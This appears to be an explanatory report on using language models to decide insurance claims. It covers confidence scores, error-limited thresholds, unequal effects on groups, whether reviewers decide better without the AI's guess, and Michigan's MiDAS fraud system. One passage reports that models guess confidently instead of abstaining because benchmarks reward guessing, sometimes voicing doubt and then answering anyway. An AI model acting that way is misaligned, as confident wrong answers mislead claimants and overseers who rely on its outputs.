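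These results show what a small model can do on an easy kind of question. Finding a phrase in a passage is more like reading the date of loss off an invoice than deciding whether a leak is old. On TruthfulQA alone, the judge scored 0.66 and the trained classifier 0.62, but with only 164 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. The judge and the stated confidence also came from the same two-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might do better at both. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and they have not published their code.

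They also didn't use any insurance claims, and the studies that do provide less evidence on confidence scores. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract details such as injury severity from synthetic workers' compensation files and attach confidence scores between 0 and 1. They report strong calibration in their summary, but their methods section lists comparing the scores with actual accuracy among the controls that a company should still add before real use. An insurer therefore shouldn't rely on the reported calibration yet. They also warn that their checks can miss an extraction that is coherent but incorrect.

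Mo, Quan and colleagues (*Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on real warranty claims to recommend a repair or other corrective action. About 80% of its recommendations nearly matched the action on record, though that action was not necessarily the right one. An insurer would still need a score to identify the other 20%.

### Whether stronger models abstain when they should

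A more capable model might make this easier by declining to answer when the file doesn't support an answer. The early evidence was discouraging. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, along with others that had one. Some of the unanswerable questions rested on a false premise or asked about something unknown. Others left out an essential detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. The insurance equivalent is a claim file without the policy's start date.

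No model was best on every type of question, and on one set of medical questions the models almost never abstained when they should have. The versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same. Training models to reason step by step reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. These models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A carefully written instruction helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

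*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models fail to abstain. This fits the result that a classifier on internal states separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. An insurer that relies only on what the model writes may be ignoring its internal states, the most useful signal.

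The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures are out of date. Kalai and colleagues tested four newer models in February 2026 and also explain why models guess. Part of the cause is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. In a simplified setting, they prove that the model's rate of false answers about arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong at that stage. Most facts about a claim are in its file, so this matters more for questions such as what a rarely used policy clause means.

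The other cause is how developers score models. Most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. An insurer that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, despite its nearly four times as many wrong answers.

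Kalai and colleagues then added an agreement check. Each of the four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the system withheld the answer if the same model judged the two responses inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after | Accuracy of the answers given, before and after |
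|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. The wrong answers that passed are the dangerous ones for an insurer, because the model gave them consistently. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% of the answers that passed were wrong.

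In another version of the test, the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, which is close to the insurer's threshold of 0.908 for refusals. Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero, which means that more than one in ten of the answers they gave were wrong. They would have scored higher by never answering. Telling a model to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore cannot replace a threshold set on measured results.

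SimpleQA is deliberately hard, while a model reading a claim file has the evidence in front of it. The companies have since released newer models. Three of the four researchers worked for OpenAI, but the results don't make OpenAI's model look better than the others.

### Setting a threshold with an error limit

The earlier thresholds relied on the score being an accurate probability. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, doesn't need this assumption. It uses past mistakes to set a threshold that keeps the expected error below a limit, however poor the score is.

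Suppose the insurer wants no more than 3% of all claims to be both automated and wrong. It runs the model on 999 past claims that have known right answers and were not used to train it. For each possible threshold, it counts the claims that would be automated and that the model got wrong. It then adds one to each count, divides by 1,000, and picks the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 3%.

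| Threshold | Automated claims | Automated and wrong | (Wrong + 1) ÷ 1,000 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 520 | 9 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 700 | 22 | 2.3% | Yes |
| 0.88 | 740 | 28 | 2.9% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 790 | 38 | 3.9% | No |

Of these four, the insurer would choose 0.88. The extra one stands for the next claim, which, to be safe, the method counts as a mistake. If the next claim comes from the same mix as the other 999, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is an automated mistake is at most 2.9%. The method works because raising the threshold never increases the number of automated mistakes. With the constant score of 0.80, the method would automate nothing.

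The insurer can also set the limit in dollars. If the worst mistake costs $5,000 and the limit is an average of $100 per claim, the automated mistakes on the 999 past claims may cost no more than $95,000 in total. Even if the next claim adds a $5,000 mistake, the total for all 1,000 claims is then at most $100,000, or $100 per claim.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits errors as a share of all claims, not just the automated ones. At a threshold of 0.88, 28 of the 740 automated claims are wrong, or 3.8%. If the insurer automated only 100 claims, the same rule would allow 29 of them to be wrong. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the error rate among automated claims, so limiting that rate requires a related method that tests each threshold as a separate hypothesis. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible samples of past claims, so a threshold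 based on one insurer's sample may allow more errors than the limit.

Without a safety margin, a threshold can miss its target even on familiar questions. Alves and Vermeersch used no such guarantee. They chose each threshold on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The classifier that used internal states met its targets, but one metamodel with a target of 97% reached 94.2%, so its error rate was almost double the intended 3%.

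A small sample can't establish that a system's error rate is very low. Lonkar proves that the upper limit on the error rate stays above zero even if a test finds no errors. After n cases without an error, the standard upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. An insurer that checks 100 automated refusals and finds no mistakes can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the insurer would need to check 299 refusals and find no mistakes.

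Thresholds can rest on very little data. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) used language models to label findings in radiology reports, with a separate threshold for each of four label types. The system could automate 55–90% of reports, with a score of 0.86–0.92 for agreement with expert labels. But the researchers set the thresholds on about 255 sentences, and probably only around 26 of those contained an uncertain finding such as "possible edema", the type the models handled worst. When no threshold met the target for a label type, the researchers used the one that came closest. An insurer with an error limit should instead stop automating any type of claim for which no threshold meets that limit.

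### When the claims change

The guarantee depends on new claims coming from the same mix as past ones. That mix changes gradually when a new product appears, as with the home battery fires mentioned earlier, and overnight after a catastrophe.

Suppose a hurricane hits, and 600 of the next 1,000 claims involve both wind, which the policy covers, and flood, which it excludes. The model has seen few such claims but scores them as highly as ordinary ones, so the insurer still automates 74% of them. If the model gets 12% of those automated claims wrong, it makes about 53 mistakes. The 400 ordinary claims add 11, bringing automated mistakes to 6.4% of all claims, more than twice the limit. The insurer could not detect this increase from the scores.

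If the scores fall instead, the insurer avoids the mistakes but may run out of reviewers. In Alves and Vermeersch's study, coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7% on unfamiliar questions. If coverage fell that far while a storm tripled claims, an insurer that normally reviews 379 of every 1,000 would have to review 2,379 of 3,000 in the same period, and homeowners without a roof would wait longest for an answer.

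Collecting storm claims and setting a new threshold helps less than one would expect from the number of claims, because claims from one storm are not necessarily independent observations. Lonkar gives the same warning about pages from one document and invoices from one supplier. A thousand claims from a single hurricane may repeat the same few situations, so a threshold that works for them may fail in the next hurricane.

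Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers, both to detect such changes and to provide new training data. Suppose the insurer sends 5% of its automated claims to reviewers who don't see the guess. This would add 37 reviews per 1,000 claims, at a cost of $2,220. The reviewers would normally find one or two mistakes, and about three after the hurricane, which is too small a difference to notice. Over 10,000 claims, they would find about 32 mistakes instead of 14. A large insurer could therefore detect the change within days of a major storm, but a small insurer might need months.

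This sample is also the only check described here, other than claimants' complaints, that can find mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Unequal effects on different groups

A threshold can work well on average and still fail one group of claimants. Jones, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues reported this problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021, summarised on the Stanford AI Lab blog). One of their tests used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a drain, so a model can learn to rely on the drain instead of the fluid. It then returns "no fluid" for patients who have fluid but are still waiting for a drain. Abstaining on low scores improved average accuracy but hardly helped these patients, because the model often gave its wrong answers about them high confidence scores.

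The researchers tested five datasets. Average accuracy rose reliably as the system abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-off group often barely improved and sometimes fell. Under their theory, for many common distributions of scores, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if the model is right on at least half of that group's cases when it answers all of them, and lowers it otherwise.

The kitchen claim could belong to such a group. The model may have learned that dark staining means an old leak, which is usually true in newer houses. Many older houses have floors that were stained decades ago, so the model could mistake a pipe that burst yesterday for seepage. The threshold is 0.90.

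| | Newer houses | Older houses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right if the company automates everything | 810 (90%) | 45 (45%) | 855 (85.5%) |
| Automated at a threshold of 0.90 | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Right among those | 588 (98%) | 14 (35%) | 602 (94.1%) |

The threshold raises average accuracy from 85.5% to 94.1%, but accuracy on the automated claims from older houses falls from 45% to 35%. Older houses make up a tenth of the claims but account for 26 of the 38 automated mistakes. Their owners are still better off than with full automation, which would have made 55 mistakes, because 60 of their claims now go to a reviewer. But the average hides the low accuracy on the 40 that are still automated.

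One remedy is to set an error limit for each group. If the insurer requires at least 95% accuracy among automated claims from older houses and no threshold achieves it, all 100 claims have to go to reviewers. The 40 extra reviews cost $2,400. If reviewers get 8% of those 40 claims wrong, they make about three mistakes, compared with the model's 26. Even if each avoided mistake were only a wrong payment costing $1,000, the limit would prevent about $23,000 in losses.

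The insurer also needs enough claims from each group to check the limit. By the same formula as before, it takes 59 automated claims without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 5%. A small group could take years to produce that many claims, and until then the cautious choice is to have a person review all of them.

Jones and colleagues favour fixing the model before setting any threshold. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas the method they tested, group DRO, minimises the error of the group with the highest error. When this made the model about equally accurate for every group, abstaining helped all the groups at roughly the same rate. Developers must know in advance which groups matter and label every training example by group. An insurer that has never recorded the age of the house could not use the method for older houses or set a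 separate error limit for them.

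## Whether reviewers decide better without the guess

Hiding a doubtful guess is worthwhile only if reviewers make fewer mistakes without it. Nobody has tested this on insurance claims, but researchers have tested it with wildlife photographs, hospital patients, knee scans, factual statements and suspicious emails. Hiding the guess generally helped where the model was less accurate than the people deciding, and hurt where it was more accurate. Telling reviewers that the model has withheld its guess also affects their decisions. This notice improved accuracy in one experiment, but in another, doctors who saw it missed more treatments.

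### Where the guess does more harm than good

Bondi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of withholding with a warned output. They recruited 198 people online and trained them on ten practice photographs, on which the AI was right nine times. Each person then judged 80 images that the system had declined to settle, 20 with each of the four messages described earlier. The model was right on half of these images. Participants' accuracy was:

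| | With a deferral notice | Without a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| Prediction shown | about 59% | about 56.5% |

The bottom row is calculated from averages in the paper. People were right about three points more often when the prediction was withheld with a notice than when it was shown with a warning, and showing it with a warning was hardly better than giving no message at all. Across both columns, people were right 60.2% of the time with the prediction hidden and 57.8% with it shown, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

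The loss in accuracy came from images the model got wrong. On those images, people who saw only the model's prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other three messages.

Wrong predictions changed more answers because participants already agreed with most of the right ones. When a prediction contradicted the answer they would otherwise have given, participants followed it about one time in six, whether it was right or wrong. Right predictions produced a net gain of 5.1 points, about 15% of the answers participants would otherwise have got wrong, and wrong predictions produced a net loss of 8.7 points, about 17% of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

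This suggests a simple rule. Let a be the reviewer's accuracy without the guess, m the accuracy of the guess, and s the share of disagreements in which she gives way. If s is the same for right and wrong guesses, showing the guess changes her accuracy by

s × (m − a)

Seeing the guess changes her answer from wrong to right in a share s of the cases where only the guess is right, and from right to wrong in the same share of the cases where only she is right. Cases where both are right count equally towards m and a, so they cancel out.

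If reviewers get 8% of doubtful claims wrong, as assumed earlier, a is 0.92. If they deferred to the guess one time in six, showing them guesses like the one on the kitchen claim, at 0.64, would lower their accuracy by about 4.7 points. Their error rate would rise from 8% to almost 13%, close to the 12% assumed earlier for when reviewers can see the guess.

The rule also changes the earlier break-even score of 0.63, below which an insurer should hide the guess. That score came from participants who were right only 58% of the time on their own. For reviewers who are right 92% of the time, the break-even score is 0.92, so the insurer would do better to hide the guess on every claim referred for scoring below the 0.908 threshold. But if reviewers are right on only 62% of the referred claims, as the clinicians in the next experiment were on their hard cases, showing a guess with a score of 0.64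 would make almost no difference.

The weak point is the assumption that s is constant. Bondi and colleagues' own participants deferred to the AI's guess more when they were unsure. A reviewer who defers only on the kinds of cases she tends to get wrong can benefit from the guess even if it is less accurate than she is overall.

Jabbour and colleagues tested withholding by giving 259 clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment, so every case called for three decisions. Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. In the AI cases, 125 clinicians saw the model's score for every cause. For the other 134, the researchers replaced the scores likely to mislead with "the model defers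 to you".

The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked for hiding:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The researchers estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the rows do not fit together exactly.)

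Seeing bad predictions clearly hurt reviewers' decisions, but the evidence that hiding them helped is weaker. The main analysis compares each arrangement with work without AI and does not directly test 55% against 50%. The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Reviewers also always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with those cases.

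The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which guesses to hide, which no insurer could do. They hid every wrong guess and a few right ones, so only about 11% of the hidden guesses were right. With the trained score from Alves and Vermeersch's study, 57% of the guesses sent to a person would be right. By the rule above, the clinicians adopted the model's guess in about one in four disagreements. At that rate, and with the same unaided accuracy of 62%, showing the guesses would lower accuracy by about one percentage point instead of 12.

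Warnings did not remove the problem in an experiment on knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 scans for a torn ligament twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it. The screen showed the AI's confidence as a percentage and a colour, and the researchers had told the clinicians not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Even so, in a range where the screen showed 25% confidence, clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. Everyone interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

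The researchers then estimated the effect of hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. Across all 40 clinicians, this would have prevented 55 switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, but also 27 corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265.

The researchers calculated this estimate from the two rounds, and nobody read the scans with only some of the AI's diagnoses hidden. The calculation assumes that clinicians who notice that a diagnosis is withheld decide as they would without any AI, which Jabbour and colleagues' results call into question. The researchers also chose the range of scores to hide using the same readings on which they measured the benefit. The assumption and this choice probably both make the estimate too favourable.

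### Where people do better with the guess

The same knee-scan experiment suggests that hiding too much of the AI's output could make clinicians slower and less accurate. Across all 200 scans, the AI raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. The clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with the AI and about 1,020 without it.

These clinicians did much better than the rule above predicts, because they could usually tell good advice from bad. When a clinician had been wrong alone and the AI was right, the clinician gave the right answer with the AI 97% of the time. When a clinician had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the wrong answer only 24% of the time. The clinicians could check the AI's advice against the scan, and they were most accurate where its scores were close to 0 or 1.

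The main evidence for showing doubtful guesses comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether factual statements were true. Each screen showed a statement, an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search. The estimates had been adjusted to match how often such statements were true. After each answer, participants saw whether they had been right.

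The analysis rests on a curve, V(x), which is the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing the AI's probability x. An AI acting alone is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so at x = 0.95, involving a person is worthwhile only if V(0.95) is more than 0.95. The researchers estimated V from a first stage in which each participant judged 30 statements. People who saw the AI's estimate were less accurate than the AI alone when it was confident, and more accurate when it was unsure.

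The curve's shape also determines whether to show the estimates. Suppose half the doubtful statements have a probability of 0.4 and half have 0.6. A person who sees these estimates is right V(0.4) of the time on the first half and V(0.6) on the second. If the company hides them and tells her only that the average is 0.5, she is right V(0.5) of the time. Showing the estimates is better if the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) exceeds V(0.5), which is true if the curve bends upwards. With made-up values of 0.71 for both V(0.4) and V(0.6) and 0.70 for V(0.5), showing them raises her accuracy by one percentage point.

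The measured curve bent upwards, so the analysis supported showing the estimate on every statement sent to a person. But the predicted benefit on doubtful statements was very small.

In the second stage, the researchers tested five arrangements. Their registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to judge eight statements under each.

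| May the AI decide alone? | What the person sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, when confident | The AI's estimate for each statement | Best of all, but statistically tied with the next row |
| Yes, when confident | Only the average probability for the referred statements | Tied with the row above |
| No | The AI's estimate for each statement | Best of the arrangements without automation |
| No | One of three levels, like a traffic light | Tied with the row above |
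| No | No estimate for the statement | Significantly worse than the two rows above |

An insurer that automates the claims its AI is confident about and refers the rest to a person has to choose between the first two rows, where the experiment found no detectable difference between hiding the guess and showing it. If a law requires a person to decide every refusal, the last three rows apply, and there showing the estimate clearly helped. But those rows include statements on which the AI was confident, and most of the benefit probably came from those statements.

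Two features of this experiment may explain why doubtful estimates did no harm. Participants saw an accurate probability, while those in the wildlife experiment saw only "animal" or "no animal". The AI and the participants also tended to make different mistakes. The correlation between their assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, which suggests that each had information the other lacked. Under Amin and colleagues' theory, it is better to show a guess when the overlap is this small, but the overlap is probably larger for insurance claims.

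The fact-checkers' main error was relying too little on the AI, the opposite of automation bias. They did so mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Whether to show people the AI's guess matters less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would send far fewer statements to people and would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide all of them.

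An earlier experiment with radiologists was less favourable to showing predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of the paper, by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. Unless someone could correct these mistakes, the best system gave most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help.

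#### Choosing case by case

Instead of always showing or always hiding the guess, a company could estimate its effect on each kind of case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing the information as

error rate with it hidden − error rate with it shown

The best policy provably shows reviewers the information only in cases where the value of showing it is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can be shown, the policy starts with the cases where that value is largest. The value has to be estimated, because the same person can't decide a case afresh both with and without the information. The method therefore needs past cases that one person decided with the information and another decided without it.

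The test used recorded human decisions from two tasks. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with or without a model's label. In the other, they named the object in a noisy image, with or without a short list of likely answers.

| Task | Never shown | Always shown | Best learned policy | Limit on the share shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81% | 30% |
| Noisy images | 77% | 85% | 86% | 90% |

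People did worse when they saw the label on every email, but much better when they saw the list on every image. On both tasks, the learned policy did slightly better than always or never showing the output. With 200 emails in the test set, the gain from 79% to 81% is about four emails, and these are the best results from several limits.

The email results also suggest that uncertain cases are the wrong ones to offer help on. Giacchetta and colleagues compared their learned policy with one that starts by showing labels on the emails a classifier is least certain about. The second policy never did better than hiding every label, and its accuracy fell steadily as it showed more. On the images, starting with uncertain cases worked better than on the emails, but the learned policy stayed ahead until it was showing help on nearly every image. The model's uncertainty identifies hard cases, but not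 which of them a person will decide better with the guess.

In two further studies with 545 participants, people either received help when the policy chose or requested it themselves, up to a limit. On the images, accuracy was 80% when the policy chose and 77% when people did. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which was not a statistically significant difference. People followed 96% of the email labels they had requested and 85% of those they had not.

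An insurer could similarly hide the guess and let the adjuster decide whether to ask for it. She would still read the file independently on claims where she doesn't ask. When she does, she might give the guess more weight because she requested it, which is a disadvantage when the guess is doubtful. Neither study included a group that received no help, so they do not show whether offering the choice is better than hiding the guess altogether.

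*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports a simulation in which hiding some predictions worked better than showing them all when the human was more accurate than the model, and worse when the model was more accurate. This is consistent with the simple rule. But the simulation had to assume how often clinicians accept the AI's recommendations, and it cannot show how real clinicians would react to a hidden prediction.

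### A deferral notice is not neutral

Reviewers usually know when a system has withheld its guess. In the wildlife experiment, telling participants that the AI had deferred, without showing them its prediction, raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the notice as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder, but the researchers did not measure the time spent on each image. Two experts also did better with the notice, but two people are too few to establish anything about experts.

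Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed 42% of the needed treatments when the system withheld predictions, compared with 31% when they worked without AI, a statistically significant difference. Withholding brought unneeded treatments back to about the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the bad predictions. The researchers note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this condition.

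They suggest two explanations. Some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent. Others may have paid more attention to the causes that still had a score on the screen, because those came to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld its output (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). If this made them concentrate harder, it did not prevent the missed treatments.

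The effect seemed to depend on experience with AI. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such a tool in their work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher under withholding than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was two points higher, and their accuracy returned to its original level. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. The experienced group also included more doctors, men and older people, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

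The results differed by profession. Bad predictions lowered the accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners by 18 points, and withholding the predictions restored 13. Doctors' accuracy fell by 10 points, and withholding restored only 2. In both groups, the rate of missed treatments was 10 or 11 points higher under withholding than without AI. These comparisons are also exploratory, but they suggest that withholding a bad prediction helps most when people would otherwise rely heavily on it.

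The experiments used different wording, which might also matter:

| Task | The message | What participants already knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife images | The AI model had deferred | The AI can hand images to people | Accuracy rose by 3.5 points |
| Hospital patients | "The model defers to you" | The AI might or might not think the disease was present | Missed treatments rose by 11 points |
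| Financial choices | "No advice available" | The AI advises when its input is judged to be beneficial | Acceptance of later advice changed |

None of these studies compared two wordings on the same task, so they cannot show which wording is best. The hospital experiment suggests that a careful explanation is not enough. Before starting, clinicians in the withholding group had to tick a box confirming that a missing AI output was not an opinion on the case and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues think fuller training might help. They did not test withholding without a message, so the missed treatments could have come from the wording or from the missing output itself.

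For claims, a notice such as "no suggestion on this claim, please decide from the file" seems safer than "this claim needs human attention", which an adjuster could read as a suspicion of fraud. This is speculation about how adjusters would react, and an insurer would have to test it. The notice should also not imply that the insurer knows the hidden guess was wrong. At a score of 0.64, the guess is probably right, so a reviewer who leaned the other way to correct for it would do worse.

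### What happens to the advice that reviewers still see

Withholding some of an AI's guesses can also change how people treat the others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people online to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. The analysis included 455 of them after exclusions. On each task, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

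One group received advice on every task. For the other group, the AI withheld its advice on two tasks chosen at random from tasks three to six. Both groups received advice on the last two tasks, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. All the advice was sound, so any difference came from how people reacted to it.

| | Advice on every task | Advice withheld on two earlier tasks |
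|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves highest on financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effects in the two rows differ by a statistically significant amount, but the fall among the less confident is not significant on its own. Self-rated experts were about a quarter of the sample, so the two effects roughly cancel across all participants. A company that measured only the average could conclude that withholding had no effect on its staff. People's reactions depended on how skilled they believed they were, and their actual accuracy on the tasks did not predict how they reacted.

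Withholding some advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from starting to ignore the rest. The researchers compared experts who always received the AI's advice with experts who sometimes had it withheld, looking at tasks on which they had first chosen a poor option. Before the AI withheld anything, the two groups accepted its advice at similar rates (57% and 61%). Afterwards, those who always received advice accepted it only 41% of the time, while those who had seen it withheld accepted it 67% of the time.

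Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the 15-point rise in acceptance partly to less mental effort. Self-rated experts who had seen advice withheld reported a burden of 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those who always received it. Other participants reported no change. But in their analysis, the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 points. Participants also reported their burden after finishing the tasks, so the analysis can't establish that a lower burden caused the rise.

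An insurer that automates every claim the model is confident about and hides its guesses on the rest would not see this effect, because its reviewers would never see a guess. The result matters more where the law requires a person to decide refusals and the insurer shows reviewers only the model's confident recommendations to refuse. Adjusters who consider themselves experts might then accept more of the recommendations they see. The advice in the experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help, but on insurance claims it would also mean accepting more of the model's confident mistakes.

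### Why the results differ, and what may apply to claims

The largest differences between the results follow from how good the guess was compared with the people who saw it:

| Cases | People's accuracy alone | Accuracy of the guess | Change when people saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife images the system had deferred | 58% | 50% | −2 points |
| Hospital predictions marked for hiding | 62% | about 11% | −12 points |
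| All knee scans, doubtful or not | 87% | 91% | +9 points |

The first two rows cover only cases that a system would withhold, while the third includes many on which the AI was nearly certain. So the experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. The evidence that people gain from an AI's guess comes mostly from tasks that include confident guesses. On doubtful cases alone, showing the guess made reviewers' decisions worse in the wildlife and knee-scan experiments and had no detectable effect in the fact-checking experiment.

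No claims adjusters took part in these experiments, so applying the results to claims is an inference. If adjusters are right much more often than the model on the claims it refers, hiding its guesses should reduce their mistakes. Adjusters could plausibly be that much more accurate when they can get information the model can't, for example by phoning the plumber. If both have only the same limited information in the file, the adjuster may be no more accurate than the model, and hiding the guess would help little.

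The effect of showing a guess also depends on the reviewer's skill. In the knee-scan experiment, the AI raised the accuracy of clinicians without sports medicine training from 79.0% to 95.5%, but that of specialists only from 96.5% to 98.2%. The non-specialists were also the most easily influenced. New adjusters might similarly gain the most from confident guesses and lose the most from doubtful ones, so the case for showing guesses selectively would be strongest for them.

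The hospital results are a concern for claims because a claims system usually has several outputs. On the kitchen claim, the screen might show that the policy is in force and the repair price is normal, but leave the cause of the damage blank. By analogy with the missed treatments, the adjuster might give the cause too little attention, although the whole claim depends on it. She might then pay or refuse too readily, depending on what she does by default when nothing stands out. An insurer could ask her to record the cause and her evidence for it before she sees the other outputs.

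The benefit of the notice in the wildlife experiment may not carry over to insurance claims either. Participants saw the notice on only half of the images, so it could draw their attention to those images. An adjuster who receives only referred claims would see it on every file.

An insurer could answer much of this question by showing its own reviewers the AI's guess on a random half of the referred claims. It would need a reliable answer for each claim to compare their decisions against, for example from a second person who has more time and doesn't see the guess. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 8% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 880 claims in each group. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a week and refers 300 of them would fill both groups in about six weeks.

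By the earlier calculation, hiding the guess can be worthwhile even if it prevents only 0.4 wrong refusals per 100 claims. Detecting a difference that small would take about 74,000 claims in each group, more than many insurers could collect before they replaced the model.

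## Whether the person who receives the claim really decides it

Participants in the experiments had the case in front of them and lost nothing by disagreeing with the model. A claims reviewer may have only a summary and a few seconds to read it, and her manager may want her to agree with the software. If so, hiding the model's guess does little for the homeowner with the wet kitchen, because the reviewer isn't really deciding the claim.

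Most public information about human review in working systems comes from audits, journalism and lawsuits, and much of it is allegation. No public record shows that any of the four American systems below hid doubtful guesses from reviewers, so they are evidence about how human review can fail, whether or not the reviewer sees the AI's guess. A German breast-screening programme comes closer to withholding uncertain outputs.

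### Michigan's fraud findings

In late 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system whose tasks included looking for people who had lied to get benefits. A state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged cases going back to 2007. A fraud finding could do more harm than an ordinary refusal, because the agency demanded repayment of benefits and added penalties.

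The agency later reviewed its findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the result for those the software had made alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim count for those in which staff had some part.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings it rechecked | Share that were wrong |
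|---|---|---|
| Software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

When staff took part, the error rate was about half as high, but nearly half of the findings were still wrong. The comparison is rough because the agency did not assign cases at random and may have given staff the more plausible ones. The figures also cover only findings that were sent out, so they leave out any benefit from staff clearing people the software had flagged.

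The agency's explanation of the reversals suggests why staff missed so much. In 72% of them, about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. Suppose a man earns $3,900 in the first three weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other ten. Averaged over 13 weeks, his wages come to $300 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. A reviewer who sees only the $300 average will probably agree that he lied.

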